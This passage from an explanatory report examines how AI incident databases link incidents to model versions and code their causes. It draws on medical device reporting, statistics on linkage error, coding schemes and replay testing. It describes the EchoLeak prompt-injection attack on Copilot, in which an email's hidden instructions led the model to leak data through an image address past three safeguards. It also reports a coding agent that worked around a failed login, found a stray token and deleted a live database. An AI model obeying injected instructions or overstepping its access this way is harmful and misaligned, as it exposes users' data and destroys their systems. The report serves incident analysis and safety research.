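Agent identifiers show whose agent took an action. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed giving each running instance of an AI system its own identifier, with information attached for those who deal with it. Companies have so far built something simpler. Since 2025, for example, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has cryptographically signed its requests to websites, so a site can confirm that they came from OpenAI. Such a signature might have shortened the five days of uncertainty at Hugging Face, but only if the agents had sent their requests through the official route, which a rogue agent may not do. The signature also identifies the operator, not the model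 version, so GovAI's recommendation on agent attribution would help victims more than it would help people who study model properties.

### What a device identifier identifies

Medicine has worked on a similar problem for more than a decade. Hospitals, manufacturers and patients used to describe the same device in different ways, which made it hard to count reports about it or find everyone affected by a recall. In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began requiring most devices to carry a standard code, the Unique Device Identifier. One part of the code identifies the manufacturer and the version or model of the device. The other can include the lot number, the serial number and the dates of manufacture and expiry.

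The FDA also requires manufacturers and hospitals to include the code in adverse-event reports if it appears on the label or packaging. Someone still has to record the code, but a nurse may have thrown away the packaging by the time a patient is hurt, and patients who file their own reports may not know the code exists.

Researchers still rely heavily on names to identify AI devices. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) report in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* that most regulators' databases did not mark which devices contained AI. Product and manufacturer names differed between countries, and sometimes between a clinical study and the product's launch. The team asked manufacturers for help, with mixed success. Even when they had traced a device's history correctly, they found it hard to judge whether evidence on an earlier version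 applied to the latest one.

Ong and colleagues recommend using device identifiers to link versions and to follow products across countries. This would solve the problem of names, but a device identifier does not always identify a software version. Under EU rules, a software change that affects performance, safety or intended use requires a new device identifier, while a minor bug fix changes only the production part of the product's code. US rules also put the version number of standalone software in the production part. If a report includes only the device identifier, an analyst may be unable to tell two versions apart.

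Identifying the device may not identify the model it uses. When AI software comes inside a scanner, the code on the label may identify only the scanner. When the software sends images to a model on a supplier's server, the supplier could replace the model without changing the version number of the software on the hospital's computer. US regulators can also approve a plan for future changes, so a manufacturer may retrain a model several times under one authorisation.

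*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a study of FDA-approved AI radiology devices in which 44.9% had received software-version updates, and adds that the link between updates and later adverse events is incomplete. An AI incident database modeled on the medical system should give the product, the software, the model and the instructions separate identifiers, because each can change without the others.

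### AI devices in the FDA's reports

The FDA has long collected reports of medical device problems in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. MAUDE is therefore a good test of whether mandatory reporting produces records that outsiders can use to judge AI's role in an incident.

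Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes an early analysis of 266 events from six years of reports. Of these events, 82% involved problems acquiring the data the AI needed, such as a poor image, and 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithms. Problems with how people used the devices were more likely to harm patients.

In *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports* (2024), Handley and colleagues examined whether AI had contributed to the problems described in 429 reports on AI devices. They judged 108 reports (25%) to be potentially related to AI, and another 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to decide. AI may therefore have played a part in anywhere from 25% to 60% of the reports.

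Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) assembled the largest of these collections in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linking 823 AI devices to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. They don't estimate how many reports had too little detail to judge AI's role, but they measured how often certain details were missing. None of the reports gave the location of the event. The date was missing from 32% of them, compared with 22% for medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation from 30%, compared with 13%. A missing date especially hinders linking, because an analyst could use the date to work out which software version was current.

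Two types of device, a system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the 943 reports. Babic and colleagues warn that these aren't necessarily the worst products, because nobody knows how often people used each device, and the manufacturers of these two may have been more diligent about reporting.

An adverse event can be reported for an AI device without the model having caused it. MAUDE classified two of the 943 events as deaths. In both, a relative had told the manufacturer of the glucose monitor that a user had died, and the reports did not connect the death to the device. In another case, a heart analysis wrongly came back negative and the patient later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst, not the software. Babic and colleagues distinguish between deaths that occur while someone is using a device, deaths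 that the device causes, and deaths that the AI inside it causes, but MAUDE's categories don't separate the three.

Incident reports would miss some model properties even if every report were linked to the correct model version. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 30 have it. The model greatly overestimates how common the disease is in this group. But a patient with an 80% chance of having the disease may still be healthy, so no single prediction is clearly a malfunction and nobody would have a reason to file a report.

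In a newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted devices instead of reports. They searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries for 903 AI devices and found records on 77. For 18 of the 77 (23%), at least one record had a code meaning "insufficient information". This figure isn't comparable with the 34.5% from Handley and colleagues, because a single report with that code was enough for a device to be counted.

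Ren and colleagues searched by manufacturer and device name, and their results show that names can be unreliable. Their European search returned 909 notices. They removed 223, about a quarter, because those notices did not concern the device itself but, for example, an accessory. Removing duplicates left 179. The researchers caught these false links by reading the notices, but they still assigned each problem to a device as a whole. If version 1 had a software fault and version 2 didn't, both versions would be counted as one device with a software fault.

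The FDA is replacing MAUDE with a single platform for adverse events. The platform launched in March 2026, and MAUDE was due to move to it in May, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to quickly replace adverse event reporters*. This should make reports easier to search. But the launch did not change what companies have to submit, as Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) explains, so the model version will still be missing from the platform if it was not reported.

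### What wrong links do to an estimate

Suppose researchers want to compare two versions of a coding agent's model using records of many risky tasks, including successful ones. Each version did half the tasks. Version A, which tends to continue after errors, deletes data in 9% of its tasks, while version B, which tends to stop, deletes data in 5%, a true difference of 4 percentage points.

Now suppose that a share λ of the links between tasks and versions is wrong at random, meaning that each wrong link joins a version to a task drawn at random from the whole collection. With λ at 20%, 80% of the tasks labelled A have a deletion rate of 9%. The other 20% have the average rate for all tasks, which is 7%. The rates that the researchers see are:

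- labelled A: 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 7% = 8.6%
- labelled B: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 7% = 5.4%

The difference is now 3.2 points. The average rate contributes equally to both groups, so it disappears in the subtraction, and in general

observed difference = (1 − λ) × true difference.

The result depends on what "wrong" means. Half of the random draws in this example come from the right version, so only 10% of tasks get the wrong label. If 20% of tasks in each group had the other version's label, the rates would be 8.2% and 5.8%, and the difference would fall to 2.4 points. A researcher who reports an error rate for links should state whether it measures the share drawn at random or the share assigned to the wrong version.

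Neter, Maynes and Ramanathan described this kind of shrinkage in *The Effect of Mismatching on the Measurement of Response Errors* (1965), which studied what happens when researchers check people's survey answers against the wrong people's records. Mismatches weaken the apparent relationship between the answers and the records and make honest respondents look inaccurate. Even a small share can cause a large error.

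If researchers know λ, they can correct for it. Here, dividing 3.2 by 0.8 recovers the true difference of 4 points. Lahiri and Larsen developed a more general method in *Regression Analysis with Linked Data* (2005), which uses the probability that each link is correct. In this example, a task labelled A would enter the analysis as 90% version A and 10% version B, and a task labelled B as the reverse. The share of version A then differs by 80 percentage points between the two labels, and the deletion rate differs by 3.2 points, which again implies a true difference of 4 points.

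The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of λ. If λ could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, the corrected difference could be anywhere from 3.6 to 4.6 points. To estimate λ, researchers could check a random sample of links against the companies' logs. The correction also doesn't recover lost information, because it enlarges the margin of error along with the difference. A margin of 1.6 points around the observed difference would become 2 points around the corrected one.

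### Errors that favour famous brands

People probably misattribute incidents involving obscure AI models to famous ones much more often than the reverse. A victim who doesn't know which chatbot a company used may call it ChatGPT, and a journalist may repeat the name.

In the invented example below, a famous model and an obscure one each carry out 100,000 tasks. Every deletion becomes public, but people attribute a quarter of the obscure model's deletions to the famous one.

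| Which model really deletes more? | True deletions, famous and obscure | Recorded deletions, famous and obscure | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The famous one | 80 and 40 | 90 and 30 | Famous model 3 times as bad, instead of twice |
| Neither | 60 and 60 | 75 and 45 | Famous model 1.7 times as bad |
| The obscure one | 40 and 80 | 60 and 60 | No difference |

The same error can exaggerate a real difference between the models, hide one or create a false one, depending on their true failure rates. If people misattributed more than a quarter of the obscure model's deletions in the last case, the famous model would look worse even though it was twice as safe. Dividing by 1 − λ would not fix any of these results, because that correction works only if the errors are random.

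Wrongly attributing an obscure model's incidents to a famous one can distort how dangerous a model property looks. For example, if only the famous model tends to press on after errors, these incidents will make persistence look more dangerous than it is. The bias reverses if only the obscure model has that tendency.

People can record the wrong model version in the same way. They may assume that an agent was running the newest model, although many customers stay on an older one for months. The database would then attribute the old model's failures to the new one, which could make a good update look harmful.

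If editors record the evidence linking each incident to a model, an analyst can check how much a result depends on weak evidence. Suppose a database attributes 75 deletions to a well-known model and 45 to an obscure one, but 30 of the 75 attributions rest only on a victim's guess. If the obscure model actually caused those 30, the true counts would be 45 and 75. The database alone couldn't show which model caused more deletions.

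## Coding the causes of a single incident

In causal coding, a coder reads the evidence on an incident and assigns contributing factors from a fixed list, noting which evidence supports each one. This step is needed because knowing which model was running doesn't explain why it failed. A fixed list makes incidents comparable, as long as it includes the causes that matter and different coders use it in the same way.

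### The but-for test

Before admitting an incident, AIID editors consider whether much the same harm would probably have happened without AI. This is a version of the legal but-for test, in which a court considers whether the damage would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Atherton and McGregor apply it generously, so the AI system need not be the main cause, and an omission can be enough to implicate it. They also warn researchers not to read an incident's title as a finding of technical causation.

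A coder can apply the same test to one factor at a time, asking whether the incident would have happened without it. Without the token's broad permissions, the PocketOS agent almost certainly would not have deleted the database. The test works well in that case, but it gives odd answers in some common situations.

Testing whether fixing a single factor would have prevented the harm can miss causes when two factors are each enough to produce it. Suppose a customer tells an agent to leave live data alone, the surrounding software drops the instruction, and the model would have ignored it anyway. Fixing only one of these faults would not have saved the data, so neither passes the test. A coder should therefore also test factors together, and record them as joint factors if only fixing both would have prevented the harm. Courts face a similar problem when two fires merge and destroy a house that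 either would have burned down. One solution is the NESS test, which counts each fire as a cause because it was a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions.

Omissions are hard to code because there are so many of them. The company didn't require approval for deletions, but the hosting firm, the insurer and the customer's accountant didn't prevent the deletion either. US guidance on medical investigations counts a failure to act as a cause only if someone already had a duty to act. That rule makes sense for assigning responsibility, but it can hide useful lessons in a new field with few settled duties. For an incident database, it seems better to count an omission as a cause if someone involved could realistically have taken the action. The missing barrier between development and live data at Replit meets this test, whether or not anyone had a duty to build it.

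Causes also exist at different levels. An agent may delete data because it continued after an error, because its training rewarded finishing tasks, and because a manager released it without testing how it handled errors. All three can pass the test. They are parts of one explanation, so it makes little sense to call the incident 60% the model's fault and 40% the manager's.

Sometimes nobody can answer the but-for question. Paeth and colleagues point out that even developers may lack the necessary facts, for example because the logs are incomplete or were destroyed. A coder's answer is then a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, and the record should label it as one.

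### From a timeline to contributing factors

A coder should work through the timeline one step at a time. At each step, the coder asks what would normally have happened, which conditions made this case different, and whether the next step would still have followed without each condition. The coder should choose labels last, because a coder who starts from the list of labels may look only for the causes on it.

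The table applies this to the PocketOS deletion.

| Step | Possible factor | Would the next step have followed without it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The login failed | The failed login itself | Probably not, since the agent was trying to get past it | The founder's account |
| The agent searched the code for another credential | A tendency to work around errors | Unclear | One run, which can't establish a tendency |
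| The agent found the token | Someone had left the token where the agent could read it | No | The founder's account |
| The agent deleted the storage volume | The token allowed deletion | No | The founder's account, which the hosting company could confirm |

The evidence is weakest for the one model property in the table. Outsiders can often establish that an agent had too much access, but they would need to see how the model behaves over many runs to establish a tendency. Coders who work from public accounts will therefore probably record access problems more often than model properties, even if the two are equally common.

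Coders also need to avoid hindsight bias. Atherton and McGregor describe editors who treat a later recall or verdict as evidence that the risk was obvious on the day of the incident. A coder can guard against this by judging each decision using only the information available at that step.

The failed login had causes too, so the coder has to choose where to stop. A reasonable place is the earliest condition that someone involved could have changed. Coders often stop before reaching it because their sources don't go back that far, and they should note this in the record. Otherwise, readers can mistake the earliest factor in a news story for the origin of the failure.

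### EchoLeak under three schemes

Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) is the AI Incident Database's scheme for coding technical causes. Pittaras and McGregor designed it for press reports that contain few technical details (*A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*). A coder first records the system's goal, which is usually clear, then infers the technology from expert knowledge and earlier incidents with the same goal, and finally infers the technical failure. Each label is marked "known" if the coder is nearly certain and "potential" if it is only likely. The coder also attaches the supporting passage and may add an explanation.

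In one incident, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them". Reports said that Facebook used neural networks for translation and that Arabic dialects were hard for machines. The coders compared this with other translation failures and inferred limited training data and distributional bias (roughly, skewed patterns that a model learns from its data) as causes.

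This is a reasonable way to generate hypotheses, but it is partly circular. If coders blame distributional bias for the first ten translation failures, they are more likely to blame it for the eleventh, so the eleven labels are not independent. Counts also depend heavily on the confidence labels. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists distributional bias as a known failure in 39 incidents and a potential one in 25. Annotators can label a failure "known" if they feel nearly certain of it, even if no one has examined the model.

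The MIT causal taxonomy is much coarser. Besides intent and timing, it records whether a human, an AI or something else was responsible, according to the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies*. Each field has three options, so there are only 27 possible combinations, none of which identifies a technical fault.

Ezell and colleagues designed their scheme for agents and divide causes into three groups:

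- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent: training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding, meaning the software around the model.
- **Contextual factors** come from a particular use: the task, the tools and the information available.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures to notice an input, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry that action out. The label describes observable behavior and does not imply a humanlike mind.

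Cognitive errors are closest to the harm and arise from causes in the other two groups. The groups can overlap; for instance, a reward function is part of the system but also defines the task.

EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw described earlier, shows what each scheme can express. An attacker would send an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded as if they were for the recipient. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and put confidential data into the web address of an image. The recipient's browser would then send out the data when it loaded the image. Aim Labs, which found the flaw, said the attack got past a filter for injected instructions, a check on outgoing links and a browser rule about permitted addresses.

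| Scheme | Plausible coding | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | Goal: chatbot. Technology: transformer. Failure: unsafe exposure or access | Why the model followed the instructions |
| MIT | Human, intentional, after deployment; or AI, unintentional, after deployment | Whether to treat the attacker or Copilot as the responsible entity |
| Ezell and colleagues | System: scaffolding missed the harmful input and output. Context: malicious email. Cognitive: an error of understanding or of decision-making | Which cognitive error occurred, and whether training contributed |

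The third scheme is the most useful here because its labels distinguish failures that need different repairs. If the model couldn't tell the email's instructions from the user's, Microsoft could mark untrusted text more clearly or train the model to recognise it. If the model recognised the email's instructions as malicious and followed them anyway, marking the text would help less. Public evidence doesn't show which happened. The three safeguards are easier to judge, since any one of them would have stopped the attack if it had worked.

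The official classification of EchoLeak's cause has changed. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an early record, classified it as command injection. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the current record, uses the general category of injection, which may be a safer choice but is less specific. The current record also lists no affected version or known exploitation, so the AIID would normally file EchoLeak as an "issue" and not an incident.

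In June 2026, researchers at the security firm Varonis disclosed another way to steal data from Copilot by prompt injection, this time through crafted web addresses, according to the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026). This second flaw is some evidence that the model itself has trouble separating instructions from data, because a second flaw would be more surprising if weak email filtering had been the only cause of EchoLeak. But the second flaw also relied on ordinary web security faults, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

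### Chains of causes and loops of control

All three schemes cover the organisations behind an AI system in little detail. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) for US military aviation to make coders examine the organisations behind an accident. They built on psychologist James Reason's theory that accidents happen when weaknesses at several levels of an organisation line up. The examples below are invented.

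| HFACS level | Flight | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | A pilot lands too fast | The agent runs a broad deletion command |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | The pilot is exhausted | An error message doesn't show which data is live |
| Unsafe supervision | A scheduler ignores rest limits | Nobody reviews the agent's deletion commands |
| Organisational influences | The airline has cut staff | The company rewards teams for fast clean-ups |

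Someone who codes only the first row might conclude that the pilot needs retraining or the model needs replacing. The lower rows suggest changes that would also protect the next pilot or model. But evidence for those rows usually comes from interviews and internal documents, so a database built on news stories would leave most of them blank, which could make organisations look blameless.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raises a more fundamental objection, arguing that accidents in complex systems often don't result from a chain of failures. Every part can work as its designers intended, and the way the parts interact can still cause an accident. Her alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. Someone or something has to keep the system within safe limits, using an internal model of its current state that is kept accurate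 by feedback. Accidents happen when this control is inadequate.

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is her method for applying this to an accident. Investigators:

1. Collect the facts and define the hazard.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controlled what, and through which commands and feedback.
3. Ask why each controller's actions made sense given what it had to go on.
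4. Look for weaknesses across the whole structure, such as poor communication or gradual changes in practice.
5. Recommend improvements.

Suppose a storage service lists a live database under an old project's name, and a coding agent proposes deleting "unused project files". The customer approves because the approval screen shows the project's name but not what the files contain, and the storage service carries out the valid command. Nobody broke a rule and no software malfunctioned, so someone coding the incident by looking for a single faulty step might choose the customer, the last person to act. An investigator using CAST would find that neither the agent nor the customer received feedback showing that the data was live.

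CAST suits AI agents well for this reason, but it is hard to use across a whole database. It takes time and requires access to the people involved, and it produces a diagram and an explanation rather than a set of labels. Two investigators can draw the control structure differently, which makes their results hard to count or compare. A database could use simple codes for every incident and CAST for the few that justify a full investigation. It could also borrow from CAST by adding a code for missing or misleading feedback.

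### The dispute over root cause analysis

People in medicine have long argued about how investigators should look for causes. Hospitals adopted root cause analysis from industry in the 1990s. A team reconstructs the event, asks repeatedly why each step happened and recommends changes. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally et al., 2017) lists eight weaknesses of the method. The name encourages teams to look for a single cause. Investigations often take place under time pressure, and hospital politics can influence their conclusions. Many recommend weak remedies, and hospitals often don't check whether the remedies worked or share the lessons with others.

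Another 2017 study supports the criticism about remedies. Kellogg and colleagues examined 302 root cause analyses from one US institution over eight years. Of the 731 solutions proposed, 20% were training, the most common type, and 15% reinforced existing policy. Similar events kept happening despite repeated analyses.

Defenders reply that these are faults in how hospitals use the method. The US National Patient Safety Foundation had already proposed a revised version in 2015, called RCA² to stress that analysis should lead to action. Under RCA², teams should expect several causes, explain what led to each human error and measure whether their changes work. It rates redesigning equipment to make a mistake impossible as a strong remedy, and training and new policies as weak ones.

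The two sides agree that most serious events have no single root cause. The defenders' version is better than what many hospitals were doing, but it still examines one event at a time, usually within one organisation. That is a serious limitation for AI, because one company may have trained the model, another built the agent and a third granted it access.

The ranking of remedies applies to AI too. Adding "never delete live data" to an agent's instructions is much like sending nurses a policy reminder, and the PocketOS agent reportedly already had such an instruction. Removing its ability to delete live data would be a strong remedy, and would work even if nobody found out why the model acted as it did.

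Regulators risk repeating medicine's mistake of looking for a single cause. In its draft template, the European Commission asks companies for a "definitive" root cause. A form with room for several factors, each with its evidence and remedy, would avoid much of what Peerally and colleagues criticised.

### How often coders agree

If two coders read the same evidence and assign different causes, a count of causes will depend on who did the coding. The simplest measure is the share of incidents on which they agree, but some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

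kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In an invented example, two coders decide whether a model property contributed to each of 100 incidents.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 10 | 10 |
| Coder A: no | 10 | 70 |

The two coders agreed on 80 of the 100 incidents. Each chose "yes" 20% of the time. If they had chosen at random at that rate, both would have chosen "yes" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of incidents and "no" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, which is poor. Of the 30 incidents in which at least one coder saw a model-level cause, they agreed on only 10.

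If each coder had chosen "yes" half the time, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. Kappa is hard to compare between studies because it depends on how common a label is, so researchers should also publish the full table.

Agreement between coders using HFACS varies widely across studies. Wen-Chin Li and Don Harris (2006) had two coders classify 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force. Raw agreement ranged from 72% to 96% across the categories, while kappa ranged from 0.44 to 0.83. In 2010, Olsen and Shorrock tested an Australian military version on air traffic control incidents and found low agreement, even when the same person coded the same incident again months later. A 2015 review of 14 studies found that most reported acceptable agreement, and that training coders and keeping close to the original scheme both helped. HFACS's two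 creators wrote the review with a third researcher, but the conclusion is plausible. Coders probably need clear definitions and practice, and a scheme that works for airline accidents may not work elsewhere.

AI databases have published much less evidence of this kind. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had two annotators independently classify every incident in an early set of about 100, followed by peer review. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page describes this process but gives no agreement figure. Annotators chose among three kinds of causes:

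- specification, where the system's behavior didn't match what people intended (45 incidents)
- robustness, where its surroundings or inputs made it unsafe (35)
- assurance, where people couldn't adequately monitor or control it (16)

Another 22 were unknown or unclear. The three categories overlap a great deal. An agent that deletes a live database after an unexpected error could fit all of them, so careful annotators could easily disagree.

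Paeth and colleagues report that refining the definitions and examples reduced differences between CSET's annotators but could not remove them. Annotators' cultural and personal backgrounds still affected their answers. The AI Incident Database has separate pages for individual annotators of the later version, so researchers may be able to calculate agreement themselves.

In AIR, a second person reviewed all 487 records but could see the first person's labels, so Kumar and colleagues rightly report no agreement statistics. People tend to accept a plausible label when they see one, so a high acceptance rate would have been weak evidence that the reviewer would have chosen the same labels independently. The review could still catch clear mistakes. To measure agreement as well, a second coder could label a random sample of perhaps 100 records without seeing the first labels.

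High agreement between coders wouldn't prove that their codes are right. If two coders read a news story that wrongly blames a user, they may both repeat the error, and their kappa would still be high.

### Language models as coders

Language models can code thousands of incidents quickly, and they already do much of this work. The OECD's monitor, for example, publishes a machine-written reason for treating each event as an incident or a hazard. Readers can check these reasons, but the reasons don't show how often the classifications are right.

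Early evidence on reports written by people was mixed. In 2023, Tikayat Ray and colleagues asked ChatGPT to identify human-factors problems in reports from NASA's aviation reporting system. NASA's analysts had also recorded about 61% of the problems it identified. Today's models are far better, but they still can't find a cause that the report leaves out.

Full agent logs contain more of the necessary evidence. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a list of 14 ways in which teams of AI agents fail, such as ignoring the task's requirements or stopping too early. Human experts who had refined the definitions together agreed closely with one another when applying them (kappa 0.88). A language model matched the experts' labels 94% of the time (kappa 0.77), which is accurate enough to be useful for sorting large numbers of logs.

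Finding the step that caused a failure proved much harder than finding the agent responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, introduced Who&When, a dataset of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the decisive error in each log, defined as the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying the exact step was right 14.2% of the time.

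The difference between these studies makes sense. A model can recognise that agents stopped too early by reading the end of a log, but to find the decisive error, it has to apply the but-for test and work out what would have happened if an earlier step had gone differently.

Later methods quickly improved on this. In *Abduct, Act, Predict*, West and colleagues (2025) had a model propose a correction to a suspect step and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. This method found the right step in 47% of the logs from automatically designed systems and 29% of those from hand-built ones, compared with 17% and 12% for their baseline. These figures all come from 2025 models, so current models would probably do better.

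The tests also have limits that better models won't remove. The logs come from failed benchmark tasks, which are usually simpler than real accidents involving several organisations. The reference answers in Who&When are human judgements about what would have happened, and those can be wrong. *AgenTracer* (2025) partly avoided this problem by correcting steps and rerunning the task to see whether it succeeded.

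Database maintainers who use language models to code incidents should compare a random sample of the models' labels with those of independent human coders, and repeat the comparison whenever they change the model. Running the same model twice is not a good substitute, because both runs may make the same mistake. Maintainers would also be wise not to rely only on a developer's model to decide whether that developer's products caused an incident.

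### Did users cause most generative AI incidents?

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, provide the most detailed hand-coded evidence on what went wrong in generative AI incidents. They assigned one or more failure types to each of 499 incidents from the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository. Two researchers coded most of the incidents independently, then settled every disagreement by discussion.

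| Stage where the problem arose | Incidents | Most common type |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination, or stating falsehoods as fact (56) |
| Design | 112 | Problematic collection and use of data (86) |
| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use (6) |

Use-related problems appeared in about 60% of the incidents. Li and colleagues conclude that most reported incidents resulted from these problems and recommend prioritizing non-technical measures, including public education and regulation.

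Li and colleagues defined a failure type as the technical or user issue that "most proximally" contributed to the harm. This rule favours causes close to the harm over earlier design decisions. If a scammer uses a cloned voice to defraud a pensioner, the scammer's action is closer to the harm than any decision about how to train the voice model. Coders could assign several types, and sometimes did. When lawyers filed invented citations, the coders recorded both hallucination and improper use, and judged both necessary for the harm. But they recorded a failure of safety guardrails in only 13 of the 499 incidents.

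News stories also make some causes much easier to see than others. Anyone can read the invented citations in the court filing. A story about a deepfake scam shows that someone meant to deceive, but it often doesn't name the tool, let alone indicate whether the tool had safeguards or why they didn't work. Suppose 200 incidents all had both a user cause and a model-level cause, and press accounts revealed the first in 90% of cases and the second in 20%. Coders would find 180 user causes and 40 model-level causes, although the two were equally common.

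Even the model-level codes usually describe what the model did, not why. "Hallucination" means the output was false, but the cause might have been poor training data, a training method that rewarded confident guesses, or a search tool that returned nothing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they often can't infer causal relationships between failures and harms from the available information.

The choice of coding scheme can also shift the cause of the same kind of incident from users to developers. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) gives apps that create sexual images of people without their consent as an example of "harm by design", because their developers built them for that purpose. Li and colleagues coded such images mainly as malicious use. Both descriptions are fair, since the developer and the user each intended the result. Hoffmann adds that outsiders generally can't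 tell which model a harmful system uses, so it is often unclear whether someone misused an existing model or built one for the purpose. Where Li and colleagues knew which tool made the images, it relied on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion. An analyst could reasonably blame the model's training data or its developer's decision to release the weights.

Comparison with other research doesn't resolve this. Li and colleagues cite a study by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 reports on AI of all kinds, which found that most harms were not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences between generative and older AI. That is plausible because deepfakes need generative AI, but Velázquez and colleagues also used language models as coders and studied a different set of incidents, so the method could explain part of the contrast.

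More technical detail probably wouldn't change the finding that people often misused generative AI in publicised incidents, since a deepfake scam, for example, always involves a scammer. But the finding doesn't show that changing models would prevent less harm than changing users' behavior. A generator that blocked requests to imitate real people might have stopped some of the 198 malicious uses, while in others the person would have switched to another tool.

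Researchers could test this by asking, for each of the 301 use-related incidents, whether a feasible change to the model would probably have prevented it, and answering "yes", "no" or "unknown". If 60 were "yes", 40 were "no" and 201 were "unknown", the share that model changes could have prevented would be between 20% and 87%. For a sample of the unknown cases, they could then ask developers for logs and have new coders who hadn't read the press accounts assign the causes again.

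## Testing a suspected cause by re-running the incident

A coder who applies the but-for test to a written record is estimating what would have happened without the suspected cause. With AI systems, investigators can often test this by experiment. Crash investigators can't repeat a flight with the same crew in the same weather, but an AI agent is software, so its developer may be able to return a copy to the moment before the failure and run it hundreds of times.

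### How a replay works

A replay means running the same incident again, or a deliberately altered version, to see whether the failure recurs. Take the coding agent that hit an error and went on to delete the customer's live database. An investigator who suspects that the error triggered the deletion would:

1. Restore the model version, instructions, surrounding software and settings, including the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words.
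2. Restore the surroundings: a copy of the storage as it stood that day, with the same tools and permissions but no connection to live systems.
3. Run the unaltered case many times and count the deletions.
4. Change one factor, here by letting the original command succeed, and run the case the same number of times.
5. Compare the two rates.
6. Repeat the comparison on related cases.

In the invented results used below, the agent deletes the live data in 40 of 100 runs with the error and in 4 of 100 without it.

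The unaltered runs show whether the investigator has restored the conditions that mattered. If the failure never recurs, something may be missing from the replay, or the failure may be rare. A deletion that happens once in 1,000 runs would not appear in a set of 100 runs about 90% of the time.

Changing only one factor is difficult. A re-run in which the original command succeeds removes both the error message and the unfinished job. To separate the two, the investigator could add runs in which the command still fails but the error message includes an instruction to stop and ask. It also helps to run the versions in random order, so that a change on the developer's servers halfway through affects them all equally.

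Testing the suspected cause on related cases matters because the result might depend on some oddity of the original incident, such as a misleading folder name. It also protects against chance findings. An investigator who tries 20 factors will probably find one that seems to make a difference, and testing that factor on new cases will show whether it really does.

### Withdrawing and reintroducing a drug

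Doctors have a similar but weaker test. If a patient develops a rash after starting a drug, the doctor can stop the drug and see whether the rash clears, which is called dechallenge. Many rashes clear up anyway, so the evidence against the drug is stronger if the rash returns when the patient takes it again. This second step, called rechallenge, can harm the patient, so doctors often skip it.

Drug-safety staff grade this evidence with standard scales, including one from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC). The table condenses the WHO-UMC criteria as listed in *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* (Manjhi, Singh and Kumar, 2024).

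| WHO-UMC category | Timing | Other explanations | Stopping the drug | Restarting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Disease and other drugs can't explain the event | Plausible response | Satisfactory result, if necessary |
| Probable | Reasonable | Unlikely | Reasonable response | Not required |
| Possible | Reasonable | Could also explain the event | Information may be missing or unclear | |
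| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable | Plausible | | |

A "certain" case must also involve a specific, recognised medical event. Two other categories cover cases that need more data and cases that nobody can assess.

The Naranjo scale, which researchers at the University of Toronto published in 1981, uses points instead. It has ten questions, which are listed in full in LiverTox, a US government reference on liver injury caused by drugs. A reaction gets one point if it improved after the patient stopped the drug. It gets two more if it came back when the patient restarted the drug, and loses one if it didn't. Ruling out other causes adds two points, and a reaction that also appears with a placebo loses one. Totals range from −4 to 13. A total of 9 or more counts as "definite", 5 to 8 as "probable", 1 to 4 as "possible" and anything lower as "doubtful".

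Assessors may answer "yes" to the question about restarting when a link is already well known and restarting would be unethical, which gives a case two points for a test that nobody did. Even without those points, a case can reach 10 and count as "definite", although the description of that grade includes the reaction returning on re-exposure.

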